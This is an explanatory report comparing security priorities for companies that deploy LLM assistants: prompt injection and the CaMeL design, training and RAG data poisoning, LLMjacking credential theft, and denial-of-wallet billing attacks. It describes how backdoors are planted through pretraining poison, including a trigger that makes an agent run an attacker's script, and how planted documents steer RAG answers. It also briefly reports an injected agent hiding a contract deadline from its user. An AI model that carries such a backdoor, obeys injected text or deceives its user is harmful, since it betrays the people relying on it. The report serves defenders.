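No filter catches everything, so OWASP recommends designing the system to assume that an attacker will eventually get past the model's instructions. The company then limits what the model may do and where its output may go. David C gives the same advice and prefers ordinary code for these limits, because a fixed rule applies however an attacker phrases a request. For example, the shop's payment system could require a staff member's approval for any refund above $50 and refuse any refund on an order that doesn't belong to the signed-in customer.

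David C also passes on a principle from a discussion between Willison and another developer, Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's level. While the shop's assistant reads a customer's email, it should be able to do only what the customer could do, such as look up that customer's orders. The rule is easy to apply to a support assistant that deals with one customer at a time, but it would be much harder to apply to a product like Copilot, which is meant to combine outside email with internal files.

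A more ambitious design separates trusted instructions from untrusted data throughout a task. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti and colleagues from Google and ETH Zurich, describes one such design, called CaMeL. David C lists the paper among the first major publications on this approach. CaMeL uses two models. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program that lists the steps. A reading model handles emails and documents but can't call any tools. Ordinary software runs the program, records where each piece of data came from, and checks a set of rules before every action.

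Suppose an employee asks the shop's assistant to find a customer's latest email and send the customer the tracking link for the order it mentions. The planning model writes a program with four steps: find the email, extract the order number, look up the link and send it to the address in the customer's record. The reading model then opens the email and returns an order number. If the email contains hidden instructions to pay a refund, they have no effect, because the program has no refund step and the reading model can't add one. The attacker could still make the reading model return somebody else's order number. But the software records that the number came from an outside email, so a rule can require the order to belong to that customer before the link is sent.

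This protection makes the assistant somewhat less useful. On AgentDojo, a set of realistic tasks for testing agents, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees, against 84% for the same kind of agent without the defence. The design doesn't suit some tasks where the next step depends on what a document says, because the planning model never sees the document. Somebody also has to write and maintain the rules. CaMeL doesn't stop a planted email from producing a false summary, since a summary calls no tool and breaks no rule.

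For a shop that pays refunds, losing a few percentage points of usefulness seems a reasonable trade-off. A company that sells a general-purpose assistant might disagree, because its customers notice the tasks the assistant can't do and rarely notice failed attacks.

### When the model has no privileges

Sceptics reply that many injections do no harm. If a chatbot has no tools and no private data, a visitor who defeats its instructions only gets unintended text on their own screen. The result may be an embarrassing screenshot or free help with homework. A company whose only LLM service is a chatbot like this, answering questions from public help pages, has little reason to put injection first.

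Willison's account of what makes an injection dangerous supports part of this reply. He warns about systems that combine access to private data, exposure to text an attacker can write, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of these prevents the kind of theft that EchoLeak made possible. As an easy first check, a company can list every assistant that has all three and see whether each could do without one of them.

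But this check is easy to get wrong. Copilot could not send email on its own, and its designers had blocked outside links and unapproved sites. Data could still leave because the chat window loaded images, which few people would have listed among the assistant's privileges. Attacks can also do harm without stealing data. In the competition, being able to read an inbox and mark messages as read was enough for an agent to hide a contract deadline from its user.

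Companies also tend to give an assistant more privileges over time, because one that can look up an order and pay a refund is more useful than one that can only quote the returns policy. Each new privilege makes an old injection more harmful without any new work by the attacker, who might even use the injection to obtain a key.

Given this objection, the case for putting injection first holds only for assistants that can read private data or take actions. For those assistants, the evidence favours spending on limiting what they can do before improving detection. Detectors and better-trained models still help by making attacks slower and easier to notice, but the refund cap works even when the model follows the attacker's instructions.

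## The case for guarding training and retrieval data

Data poisoning means planting material in training data, a document store or an agent's memory so that the model later misbehaves. The argument for guarding this data first is that a planted text can keep affecting the model for months and reach every user who asks about its subject, often without anyone noticing. An indirect injection, by contrast, takes effect when the model reads it and does not have to persist.

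A service like the online shop's assistant can take in poisoned data at four places.

| Place | Who can write to it | How long the effect lasts | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data, the huge body of text on which a provider first trains a model | Anyone who can publish on a web page that the provider collects | As long as the model is in use, though later training may weaken it | The provider deletes the text and trains a new model |
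| Fine-tuning and feedback data | Staff, contractors and, if the company trains on ratings or conversations, its users | Until the company replaces the fine-tuned model | Go back to the earlier model, clean the examples and train again |
| RAG document store | Editors, anyone who can upload files, and the authors of any outside pages the store copies | Until someone deletes the document | Delete the document and its entries in the search index |
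| Agent memory | The agent, and through it anyone whose text the agent reads | Every later session that uses the memory | Delete the entry or restore an earlier copy |

The shop's document store is more open than it looks, because customers write the support tickets in it.

### The 250-document study

Earlier research on pretraining assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data. If so, large models would be safer, because even 0.1% of a very large dataset is more text than most attackers could plant. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published evidence against this assumption.

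Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tried to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, scattering 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. Each model normally received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They trained three models for each set-up, including extra set-ups with half or double the usual text, for a total of 72 models.

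Each poisoned document contained a little ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The attack succeeded if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 documents the attack failed.

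The 250 poisoned documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the 13-billion-parameter model. They made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data, but the poison worked about equally well on both models. This is probably because larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which offsets the dilution.

Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. Souly and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger was present. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. A company that fine-tunes a model therefore can't count on clean examples to offset poisoned ones.

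The pretraining result shows less than readers might infer from the headline number. The backdoor made the model produce gibberish, a nearly harmless behaviour that the researchers chose because they could measure it without further training. They didn't test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also notes that the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to leak data.

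### Harmful behaviour and later training

In an October 2026 follow-up, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor planted in pretraining data could make a working agent download and run an attacker's script. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, with poison making up 0.1% of the text, then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer.

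The most effective poison stated the rule in ordinary prose, for example in a note about a software change, so a filter had no unusual format to look for. One trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which might already exist on the target's own computers. When the trigger was present, the largest agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 51.9% and 13.1% for the two smaller agents. A rare string that the attacker would have to plant worked on only 10.5% of prompts, even with the largest agent. Without a trigger, the agents almost never issued the command.

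This attack needed far more poison than the gibberish one. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the training data contained about 500,000 poisoned documents, 2,000 times as many as in the earlier study. With 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare string, the largest agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. Hu and colleagues expect commercial models to be at least as vulnerable because the attack's success rate rose with model size, but their largest model is far smaller than commercial ones.

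A milder attack showed the opposite trend. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted claims that favoured one brand over a rival. Before fine-tuning, models of 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters both shifted towards the favoured brand by about 19 percentage points at a poison rate of 0.1%. After clean fine-tuning, 7.4 points of the shift remained in the smaller model and 2.6 in the larger. The trends may differ because ordinary fine-tuning affects how a model compares products but rarely includes a backdoor's trigger. The experiments also differ in other ways, so it is still unclear which trend would hold in a commercial model.

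Graf and colleagues also estimated how often a comment posted on a web page would end up in a training set:

P(included) = P(page accepts comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

The three estimates were 0.034, 0.719 and 0.055, which multiply to about 0.0013. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the final data would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated posting. These figures come from simulated comments on saved pages and one public set of filters, and a commercial developer's filters may be stricter.

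Some developers also have a model rewrite their training text. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims. The attack in the 250-document study might therefore fail against such a developer, while a plausible false claim would be more likely to succeed.

### Planted documents in a RAG store

Poisoning a document store is much simpler, because the attacker doesn't have to affect training. The search must retrieve the planted text for the chosen question, and the text must then lead the model to give the attacker's answer. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, wrote texts to meet both conditions without seeing the store or querying the model. On one set of general-knowledge questions, they planted five texts per question among about 2.7 million clean ones, and the model gave the attacker's answer 97% of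 the time.

Later attacks need only one poisoned text. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a text that described the correct answer as outdated and the false one as the latest information. The attack worked on 84% to 98% of questions with models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o.

*DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) compared five single-document attacks on newer models, using 100 questions from each of three datasets. Against GPT-5.5, success ranged from 29% to 91%, and the "latest information" attack worked best. The most effective attack on GPT-5.2 was a document that told it what to answer, which succeeded 91% to 99% of the time. Newer models are therefore not reliably safer, and a company that tests its assistant against only one attack may miss one that works.

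These percentages probably overstate the harm. Zhurekbay and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the false answer appeared anywhere in the response, even if the model mentioned it only to reject it. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, tested this on an older Llama model. With one planted passage per question, the false answer appeared in 60 of 100 responses, but a second model classified only 35 as endorsing it.

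Attacks on real document stores can also fail because the stores usually split documents into short chunks, which can cut a planted text in half, and because customers rarely use the exact wording the attacker expected. In *Confundo*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that rephrasing the question reduced the success of earlier attacks by 40% to 50%. They then trained a model to write planted texts that work even when the store splits them or the customer rephrases the question. These texts succeeded 88% of the time in their main test, and rephrasing reduced this by only 7%.

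A test on building regulations better indicates what might happen in a specialised store. In *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026), five planted passages consistently produced the attacker's value for 22% of the targets, but the correct value was missing from about 60% of the answers. Making an assistant unreliable may therefore be easier than making it repeat a particular lie.

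### Why poisoning might come first

Limits on a model's actions don't help much against false information. If a planted ticket says customers have a year to return goods, the shop's assistant can repeat this to every customer who asks. A cap on refunds limits the money the assistant pays out directly, but the shop still has to deal with everyone who relied on the answer.

Injection detectors can miss a planted text that presents a false answer as new information, because it contains no instruction. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested a detector that uses a language model. It caught 95% of planted texts that contained instructions, but only 10% of those that presented a false answer this way.

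Detectors designed for poisoning have weaknesses too. Dahal and Xiong tested one that looks for unusual search scores. When one of the five retrieved passages was planted, the detector intercepted 59 of the 60 responses containing the false answer. When all five were planted, it intercepted none, apparently because no normal passages were left for comparison.

False alarms are another difficulty. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) describes a filter that wrongly removes fewer than 6% of clean texts in most tests. If the shop had 1,000 articles, one of them poisoned, a filter with a 6% false alarm rate would flag about 60 good articles along with the bad one, and someone would have to review them all.

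A backdoor in the model itself is even harder to find. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on general tests and command-line tasks, so a normal evaluation would not have revealed the backdoor.

### What a deployer can actually defend

Sceptics of this priority argue that few malicious cases have been confirmed in production. All the success rates above come from experiments in which researchers planted their own texts, so they show what an attacker could achieve but not how often anyone tries. Supporters can reply that victims may mistake poisoning for an ordinary model error. This is plausible, since models do make such errors, but it doesn't show that hidden attacks are common.

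The other objection is that most companies that deploy LLM services don't train models. The shop can't inspect its provider's pretraining data. According to *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), defences that look for poison in a finished model need access to the model's internals, which a company renting a model doesn't have. The shop's main defence against a pretraining backdoor is to limit what the assistant can do. It needs the same limits against prompt injection, so pretraining poison gives it little reason to spend more.

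This objection is convincing for pretraining, and for fine-tuning if the company doesn't do any. It doesn't apply to the document store or the agent's memory, which nobody else will defend. How urgently they need guarding depends on who can write to them. A store that holds only articles by a few trained employees is a much harder target than one that copies public web pages or customer tickets. In a small store, a planted text may also compete with fewer documents for retrieval. In *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026), one planted rule made up 1.6% of the knowledge base, and the search retrieved it for about 85% of prompts.

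### Permissions, records and rollback

The shop can start by restricting write permissions. It can require a second employee to approve any change to an article about refunds, prices or safety, and it can stop the assistant from saving a customer's claims to shared memory. An attacker with a stolen staff account could still get around some of these rules.

The shop can deal with the support tickets by keeping them in their own index. The assistant can then search them for troubleshooting tips and take its answers about policy only from approved articles. This loses some useful information, but a wrong tip about resetting a device usually does less harm than a wrong answer about refund policy.

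More elaborate defences compare sources while the model is answering. One has the model check retrieved documents against what it already knows. In Zhurekbay and colleagues' tests, this cut the success rates of all five attacks to between 4% and 12% on GPT-5.2, but left them at 31% to 77% on the smaller GPT-5-mini. The test questions were about public facts, and a model has no independent knowledge of the shop's returns policy, so the shop should expect less protection. Another defence has the model answer separately from different groups of documents, then takes a vote among the answers. It reduced the success rates on GPT-5.2 to between 8% and 37%, but it needs several good documents on the same subject, and a shop may have only one article about returns.

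Telling the model to be careful is unreliable. In Dahal and Xiong's test with one planted passage, a warning about untrustworthy evidence increased the number of endorsed false answers from 35 to 61. Skeptical instructions worked much better on GPT-5.2 in Zhurekbay and colleagues' tests, so a company should test any warning on the model it uses.

Provenance records, which list each document's author and origin, let the shop trace a bad answer to its source. A hash, a short code that changes whenever the text does, reveals tampering. In their proposal for monitoring LLM applications, Zhang and colleagues also recommend watching for a document that dominates the search results in unrelated sessions. Model providers can use provenance on a larger scale. Graf and colleagues suggest that providers give less weight to pages with open comment forms and compare copies of a page over time to find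 newly added comments.

Testing is better at finding false information in the document store than at finding backdoors in a model. The shop can write 100 questions with known answers, in several wordings, and run them after every update. This would catch a false returns policy, but not a lie about a subject the questions don't cover. A company that fine-tunes can also compare the new model with the old one on suspicious phrases and on its own file names, but it can't try every trigger.

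Rollback means returning to a version from before the attack, so the shop needs dated copies of its documents, memory and any fine-tuning data. After restoring the documents, the shop also has to rebuild the search index, clear any saved answers, and delete memories that the agent formed from the bad text. Deleting those memories is practical only if each one has a record of its source. If the shop has logged which documents each answer used, it can then contact the customers who received the false policy.

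## The case for putting accounts and credentials first

Prompt injection and poisoning only work if the model mishandles the text it reads. A thief with a company's API key doesn't need the model to make a mistake, because the company is billed for every answer the thief requests. People who favour securing accounts and credentials first argue that attackers who want money have noticed this and now steal keys instead of attacking the chatbot.

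The main proponents are the cloud-security company Sysdig and two parts of Google: the Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), which tracks attackers, and Mandiant, which companies hire to investigate break-ins. All three sell protection against the attacks they describe. Mandiant is also more likely to hear from companies with large losses, so its cases may be a poor guide to the typical theft.

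Thieves have reason to prefer a stolen provider key to a support chatbot. According to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026), GTIG acknowledges that small-time thieves do talk support chatbots into unrelated work. At the online shop, a visitor who tries this gets a cheap model with standing instructions to steer every answer back to parcels and refunds, while a thief with the provider key can avoid both.

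A valid credential can also make an attacker's activity look legitimate, as eSecurity Planet's *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* warns. An injected email contains odd text that a filter might catch, whereas a thief's requests can be ordinary. John Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, adds another reason that theft is hard to detect, though it may be temporary. In LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report, he argues that this is the best time for hackers to slip in unnoticed, because companies are only starting to work out how much AI they will use. A finance team that expects the bill to double every quarter will struggle to notice an increase caused by theft.

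### How LLMjacking began

Sysdig described the first case in May 2024 and coined the name LLMjacking. The attackers broke into a system that ran an outdated version of Laravel, a framework for building websites, and found cloud credentials there. Their script could check credentials against ten AI services, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon's Bedrock, without running any real prompts. On Bedrock, the attackers sent deliberately faulty requests and learned from the error messages whether a credential gave access to a model.

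Sysdig noted that people had often discussed attacks on AI, but "mostly around prompt abuse and altering training data". The attackers it described apparently meant to sell access to the models through a reverse proxy, which would hide the stolen credentials from the buyers.

The headline figure from this case, $46,000 a day, is a worst-case calculation and not a bill that anyone received. Sysdig assumed that a thief used Claude 2 at its full quota of 500,000 tokens a minute in four of Amazon's regions, at an average price of $0.016 per thousand tokens:

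500 × $0.016 × 60 minutes × 24 hours × 4 regions = $46,080 per day

A thief who uses the whole quota also locks the company out of its own models.

In the 2024 case, the victim had already enabled the models. Four months later, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) reported that attackers had begun enabling models that the victim had not. At the time, Bedrock customers had to request access to a model before using it, and Amazon usually granted it quickly. Sysdig warned companies not to treat this step as a security measure, since a thief with enough permissions can complete it too. Some attackers also turned off the detailed logs that would have recorded their prompts, whereas in the earlier case they had only checked whether those logs were on.

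Sysdig counted more than 85,000 requests over several months, including 61,000 in three hours on July 11, 2024. About 95% of the prompts it examined were role-play, much of it sexual. One user seemed to be a student at a Russian university, where sanctions had cut off legal access, and was using a stolen account for a project about chatbots. Sysdig could read only the prompts of people who had left logging on, so more careful users may have had other purposes. Still, much of the early demand came from people who wanted a good model and couldn't or wouldn't pay for it.

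By January 2026 a marketplace called silver.inc was selling this kind of access, according to Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks*. A different attacker was searching for exposed servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools and data. If one of these servers has no login, the attacker may be able to use it to reach the company's files and databases without stealing a credential.

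### The November 2026 report

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (November 2, 2026), written with Mandiant, describes a more organised business. Mandiant had responded to several incidents that year at financial, retail, technology and transport companies in North America, South America and the Asia-Pacific region. Charges in individual incidents exceeded $100,000 in a single day, and the total at some organisations reached $1 million before they cut off the attackers, according to figures quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*.

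The table follows the attacks from the first credential to the sale. The middle column draws on Help Net Security, TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* and Clubic's *Abonnements IA à prix cassés pour les clients*, a French article. The last column is a judgement about where a defender could look. A service account is a cloud identity that belongs to a program instead of a person.

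| Step | What attackers did in one or more incidents | Where a defender could look |
|---|---|---|
| Get a credential | Collected API keys from public code; stole service account keys, GitHub tokens and session tokens | Public code, and logins from unfamiliar places |
| Test it | Sent requests too small to set off a spending alert | First use of a key from a new address |
| Gain privileges | Searched code, databases and secret stores for more credentials; exploited a flaw in a gateway | New administrator rights and unusual database searches |
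| Switch on models | Enabled AI services that the victim had off; signed the victim up for pay-as-you-go plans | Any newly enabled service or new agreement |
| Keep access | Created backdoor accounts, one of them disguised as an internal billing tool | Accounts that no employee can explain |
| Sell it | Relayed other people's requests through the victim's account | A jump in calls, or calls to expensive models |

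A group that GTIG calls UNC6993 used several of these steps. It entered one cloud system through a misconfigured service account key. It also set up a fake portal for joining a community of LLM users and tricked visitors into pasting data that included an active access token, which let the group in without a password or a second login step. Once UNC6993 had keys to a victim's models, it tried to create more keys and switch on related services, and quickly ran up more than $100,000 in charges.

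Another attacker signed victims up for pay-as-you-go plans and chose the premium models. To get around rate limits, the attacker repeatedly created service accounts and soon deleted them, a method Google calls "burn and rotate". The attacker also watched the victim's billing page to see how much the theft was costing. Limiting each account's requests is therefore ineffective if any administrator can create more accounts.

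The attackers' activation of models is the step that matters most for deciding who is at risk. In several of Mandiant's cases, the company's AI services were off when the attackers arrived. Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem*, a report from a Google briefing in Warsaw, concludes that any company with a cloud account can become a victim, even if it doesn't use language models. Such a company has no prompts to protect and no reason to read OWASP's list for LLM applications.

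### The gateway as a target

The flaw in the table, CVE-2026-40217, affected LiteLLM, a widely used open-source gateway. An attacker exploited it to turn ordinary access keys into administrator credentials. A gateway normally improves security, but it also stores the keys for every provider the company uses, so an intruder who takes it over gets them all.

In March 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP used a compromised security scanner to plant malicious code in LiteLLM, and investigators later linked the stolen data to about 2,500 organisations. In June, the US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed that attackers were exploiting a separate flaw in LiteLLM. Anyone with a valid LiteLLM key, even one with few privileges, could use this flaw to run commands on the server (Help Net Security, *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)*, 2026).

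On October 21, attackers published another malicious version of LiteLLM, which stayed on the main Python download site for less than two hours. It was built to collect cloud logins and AI keys and ran whenever Python started, even in programs that never used LiteLLM. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026), LiteLLM believes the attackers had taken its engineers' GitHub tokens from the logs of an internal gateway. The coding assistant Claude Code sometimes includes a user's token in its output, and a gateway that records full responses will record the token too. The logs that help a company detect injection and poisoning can therefore leak credentials, so they need the same protection as the keys.

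A small service with one provider and one application may be safer with a short-lived credential and no gateway. A company with dozens of applications probably still benefits from a gateway if it installs updates promptly and keeps the gateway off the public internet.

### Who buys stolen access

Google's investigators found that the criminals who break into company accounts often supply the credentials to others, who sell the access. The sellers run LLM mixers, illicit services that pool stolen access from many victims. When a customer sends a request, the mixer forwards it to the model with one of the stolen keys, returns the answer and records the usage. The customer pays the mixer for this usage, which the provider bills to the victim.

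This division of labour makes more credentials worth stealing. An intruder who has no use for a language model can still sell access to one, and many of the customers who buy access to premium models couldn't break in themselves. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes forum members who ask each other for help with basic setup.

The best-documented mixer is Jet Night, which offers unlimited use for about $60 a month. An attacker who supplied it with stolen keys made more than 500,000 calls in less than eight hours, and the victim organisation faced nearly $1 million in token costs, or just under $2 per call. A support conversation at the online shop would cost about five cents even on Claude Fable 5.2, so Jet Night's customers were probably doing much heavier work, such as running coding agents that send long files back and forth.

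If Jet Night paid for its tokens at $2 a call, a subscriber would use up the monthly fee in about 30 calls. A comparable legitimate plan costs $100 to $250 a month. These figures support GTIG's conclusion that Jet Night can make a profit only with stolen keys.

But cheap access doesn't always come from theft. ITPro's *Cyber criminals are selling discount AI tokens on underground forums* reports that some sellers collect free sign-up bonuses and start-up credits, then resell them. That costs the AI companies money, but no customer receives a surprise bill.

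Techzine reports that one operation sold stolen access at 40% to 60% below retail, while LB.ua reports discounts of up to 97%. At a 97% discount, a seller would earn $30,000 from usage that costs the victim $1 million. Because the thief doesn't bear that cost, the victim's loss depends more on the account's quota and how long the theft goes undetected than on what the thief hopes to earn.

Mixers are vulnerable because a stolen key stops working once the victim finds out and revokes it. Jet Night has announced several outages on Telegram, probably caused by victims revoking keys. Some sellers promise free replacements if a provider blocks an account. Faster detection therefore hurts the whole trade, because mixers have to buy or steal more keys to serve the same number of customers.

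### Rising prices and stolen company access

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on September 8, covers the trade in AI accounts. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* reports that GTIG saw more buyers and sellers during 2026, and that the average advertised price of an account more than doubled. Jamie Collier, an adviser at GTIG, told the Warsaw briefing that criminals pay little for a personal AI account but will pay for a company one. The price increase is consistent with growing demand for stolen access, but the average would also rise if sellers had switched to more expensive kinds of account.

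The supply of stolen credentials is growing too. GTIG found an exposed criminal server that held more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys for cloud platforms and AI services. In a separate case, an attacker used an AI coding chatbot and multiple AI agents to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of credentials in less than six hours.

Attackers also steal API keys from developers' computers. ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度*, a Japanese summary of the September report, says that password-stealing malware now looks for the settings files of AI tools, which often contain paid API keys in plain text.

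In one of Mandiant's cases, an attacker entered a company's Google Cloud account using a single GitHub token that a developer had accidentally exposed. The attacker switched on Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI service for businesses, set up a publicly reachable gateway, and created a service account with editing rights to keep access. The attacker then searched the company's databases for more keys, requested a higher quota of graphics processors (the chips that run AI models), and ran several large machines at the company's expense. SiliconANGLE dates the theft of computing power to April.

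The attacker also ran a RAG system on the victim's own data. A refund from the cloud host would not undo this, so LLMjacking is more than a billing problem. For supporters of putting accounts and credentials first, a large part of the argument is that the same stolen credential can provide free computing, private data and a lasting foothold.

### Which controls would have helped

Short-lived credentials limit how long a stolen copy is useful. Instead of using a permanent key, the shop's server proves its identity to the cloud host and receives a credential that expires after, say, an hour. 24tv.ua's *Понад 2500 жертв і терабайти таємниць* reports that, nearly five months after the March thefts through LiteLLM, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont said some of the stolen keys still worked, even though affected organisations had publicly reported replacing them. One-hour credentials would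 have expired long before then. NIST also recommends that AI agents use credentials that are valid only for as long as they are needed and only for the intended recipient.

A thief with a high quota can still run up large charges in an hour. The attacker who supplied Jet Night did so at a rate of about $125,000 an hour. A thief who controls the shop's server can also keep requesting new credentials, and in a case CrowdStrike investigated, the thief used a long-term key to obtain temporary ones. Expiry works best against copied keys that someone sells or uses later, which is the trade the mixers depend on.

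Narrow permissions reduce what a thief can do in that hour. The shop's assistant only needs permission to run one model. UNC6993 and the other attackers relied on permissions it doesn't need, such as those to create keys, enable other models, raise quotas or change the logs. GTIG also recommends separate keys for different models and environments, so that a thief can't use a simple tool's key to run the most expensive model. If the shop's key works only with Claude Haiku 5.5, a thief who uses tokens that would cost $1 million on Fable 5.2 would add about $12,500 to the shop's bill. A mixer that advertises the latest models would also have little use for the key.

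These limits are easy to set for a new service but can be tedious for an old one, where nobody remembers which program needs which permission. The identities that can enable services or create other identities are a sensible place to start, because there are few of them and their misuse does the most damage.

Secret scanning searches code for text that looks like a credential, ideally before a developer publishes the code. It would probably have caught many of the API keys that one group collected from public GitHub code, and perhaps the token in the Mandiant case. It can't catch a session token that an employee pastes into a fake portal or a key that malware copies from a laptop. The company also has to revoke any key it finds, not just delete it from the latest version of the code, because older versions usually remain available and somebody may already have copied the key.

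Phishing-resistant login usually relies on a physical security key or a passkey, which will only complete a login on the genuine website, so a fake login page can't collect anything useful. Collier lists this kind of login among the few simple decisions that quickly reduce the risk, and it protects the administrators who can enable models. But it doesn't stop a thief from stealing a session token after the login, as UNC6993's portal did. It also doesn't protect service accounts, because a program can't touch a security key. Companies therefore still need short sessions for people and short-lived credentials for programs.

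An alert on newly enabled models is the control most specific to LLMjacking. GTIG advises companies to treat any unauthorised activation as a serious security incident. A company like the shop might enable a new model only a few times a year, so false alarms should be rare, and someone can check each alert with a phone call. Unlike a spending alert, this one can also arrive before the expensive requests begin.

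The warning may come only minutes before the charges, so blocking is better where possible. A company can set a rule across its cloud organisation that forbids AI services in every account that doesn't need them. Accounts that do use models are harder to protect this way, since a thief may find the right model already enabled. The company has to watch those accounts for unusual volume, new locations and attempts to turn off logging. Sysdig found that Amazon's basic activity log still recorded model calls after attackers had turned off the detailed one, so it is a good place for these alerts.

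Once an alert is confirmed, eSecurity Planet advises companies to revoke active sessions and replace exposed credentials before they remove what the attacker built. In the "burn and rotate" case, an administrator who deleted suspicious service accounts one at a time would never have caught up. The removal is still necessary, because a password reset alone leaves any new servers and accounts in place.

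### Is this just ordinary cloud security?

Critics can say that none of this is specific to language models, and Mend.io's point about twenty-year-old controls supports them. Red Canary's *Cloud Service Hijacking* lists LLMjacking alongside the use of hacked accounts to send spam emails and text messages. Researchers at the security company Check Point found two more serious flaws in LiteLLM and said both belonged to "well understood classes of security error", according to ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft*. Collier himself argues that companies can't discuss threats to AI separately from threats to the cloud.

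The critics are right about the break-in and about most of the controls, but a thief can now turn access into a loss more quickly. The closest older crime is cryptojacking, in which intruders use a victim's computers to produce cryptocurrency. It drains resources gradually, so a company that checks its bill once a month might find an unpleasant but tolerable charge. If a thief gains access to a premium model, the same company could lose $1 million overnight. Controls that were adequate against cryptojacking, such as monthly spending reviews or yearly key replacement, are too slow to prevent losses like this.

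Some of the warning signs are new as well. A general cloud-security team may not know that enabling a model is dangerous, or that a company's AI gateway holds credentials for five providers. Attackers also keep up with product changes. When Amazon introduced a new way to call models on Bedrock, Sysdig saw attackers using it within 30 days, and alerts written for the old method didn't cover it.

The objection is also a reason to do this work early, though its supporters may not intend that. If companies already know how to apply these controls, they are probably among the cheapest improvements an LLM service can make. A company can replace a permanent key this week, while nobody knows how to stop prompt injection completely. The controls' familiarity may still mean that the general security budget should pay for them.

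It is harder to tell how common these thefts are. Collier says that Google knew of only a handful of incidents at the start of 2026 and now sees a criminal ecosystem, but a few cases of $1 million don't establish the risk to an average company. In ITWeb's *LLMJacking raises the stakes in cyber security*, however, Allan Juma of the security company ESET calls LLMjacking niche and says there is little data on it from South Africa, although he names large banks and telecoms companies there as primary targets.

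Most credential controls also fail to protect the shop from an attacker who doesn't steal a credential. If instructions injected through an email cause the assistant to pay a refund, the assistant uses its own valid credential, so short expiry and secret scanning don't help. Narrow permissions do help, because they limit what the credential can be used for, whether by a thief or by a deceived assistant. A company that can adopt only one of these controls should probably start with narrow permissions, unless it has permanent keys in use that nobody has replaced for months.

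## The case for treating the bill as a target

Every request to a deployed LLM service costs its owner money, so an attacker can do harm just by using the service heavily. This attack is called denial of wallet, and it doesn't require stealing data or keys. The argument for dealing with it early is that the bill can exceed a small company's savings overnight, while a basic spending cap takes minutes to set. Much of the evidence comes from victims who posted their bills on forums and may have left out their own mistakes.

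### Four ways to run up a bill

A thief can use the company's key or sell access to it through an LLM mixer. The other three routes don't require a stolen credential.

An outsider can send expensive requests to a public service. Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget* reports that this happened to Jesse Davies, an Australian AI consultant who used separate keys for each project, two-factor authentication and audit logs. Months earlier, Davies had published an app from AI Studio, Google's tool for building on its Gemini models. An attacker found the app's web address and sent it more than 60,000 requests overnight. Google's software attached Davies' key to each request, so the attacker never needed to see it. The bill was about $18,400, or roughly 30 cents a request.

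A visitor can run up the bill without being hostile. *I spent $200 a month to SEO-poison Google search results* (Yue, 2026) describes a demo website on which Gemini wrote a new page for every visit. After a $600 bill, Yue checked the logs and found that all the traffic came from one of Google's search crawlers. Every page had new links, so the crawler never ran out of pages to fetch.

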